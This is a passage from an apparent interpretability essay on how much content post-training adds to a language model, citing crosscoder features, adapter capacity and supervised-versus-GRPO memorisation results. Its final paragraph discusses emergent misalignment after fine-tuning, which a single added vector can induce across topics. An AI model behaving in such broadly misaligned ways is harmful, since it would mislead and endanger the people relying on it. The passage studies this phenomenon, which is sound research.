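Broad post-training, which turns a base model into a general assistant, is the next most likely case. It changes style, format, refusals and knowledge together, and may include thousands of judgments about unusual requests that no common rule covers. The 1,600 crosscoder features needed to close half the gap between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version are some evidence for this, as are the 1.6 billion numbers in the adapter for a reasoning model. But neither study searched for the shortest account, so neither figure establishes a minimum.

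How much content post-training adds seems to depend on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted random codes in the training data and trained the same kind of adapter in two ways. With supervised training, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several of the model's own answers to each question, it stored none. The model rarely or never guessed the right code, so it received little or no reward for correct codes. If this holds beyond one small model and artificial tasks, reinforcement learning leaves fewer arbitrary facts for an explanation to list.

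The case is weakest for elicited traits, which the base model can already produce. Tan and colleagues also trained adapters on three-digit addition, which their base model already got right 77% of the time. Supervised training and GRPO both raised accuracy to about 94%. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO about 57. Each adapter had 2.2 million parameters, enough to store more than 4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The 193 and 57 bits exclude what the adapters learned about addition in general, so they don't measure the full length of an explanation. They do show that an adapter can improve an existing skill while memorizing very little.

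Emergent misalignment also looks more like an elicited trait than a set of stored facts, since adding a single vector can cause it across many topics. When a direction fails to transfer between fine-tunes, that is evidence against a universal explanation, but each fine-tune could still have a short explanation of its own. The misalignment that remains after researchers remove a direction is harder to classify, but it would make a faithful explanation long only if it came from very many small effects.
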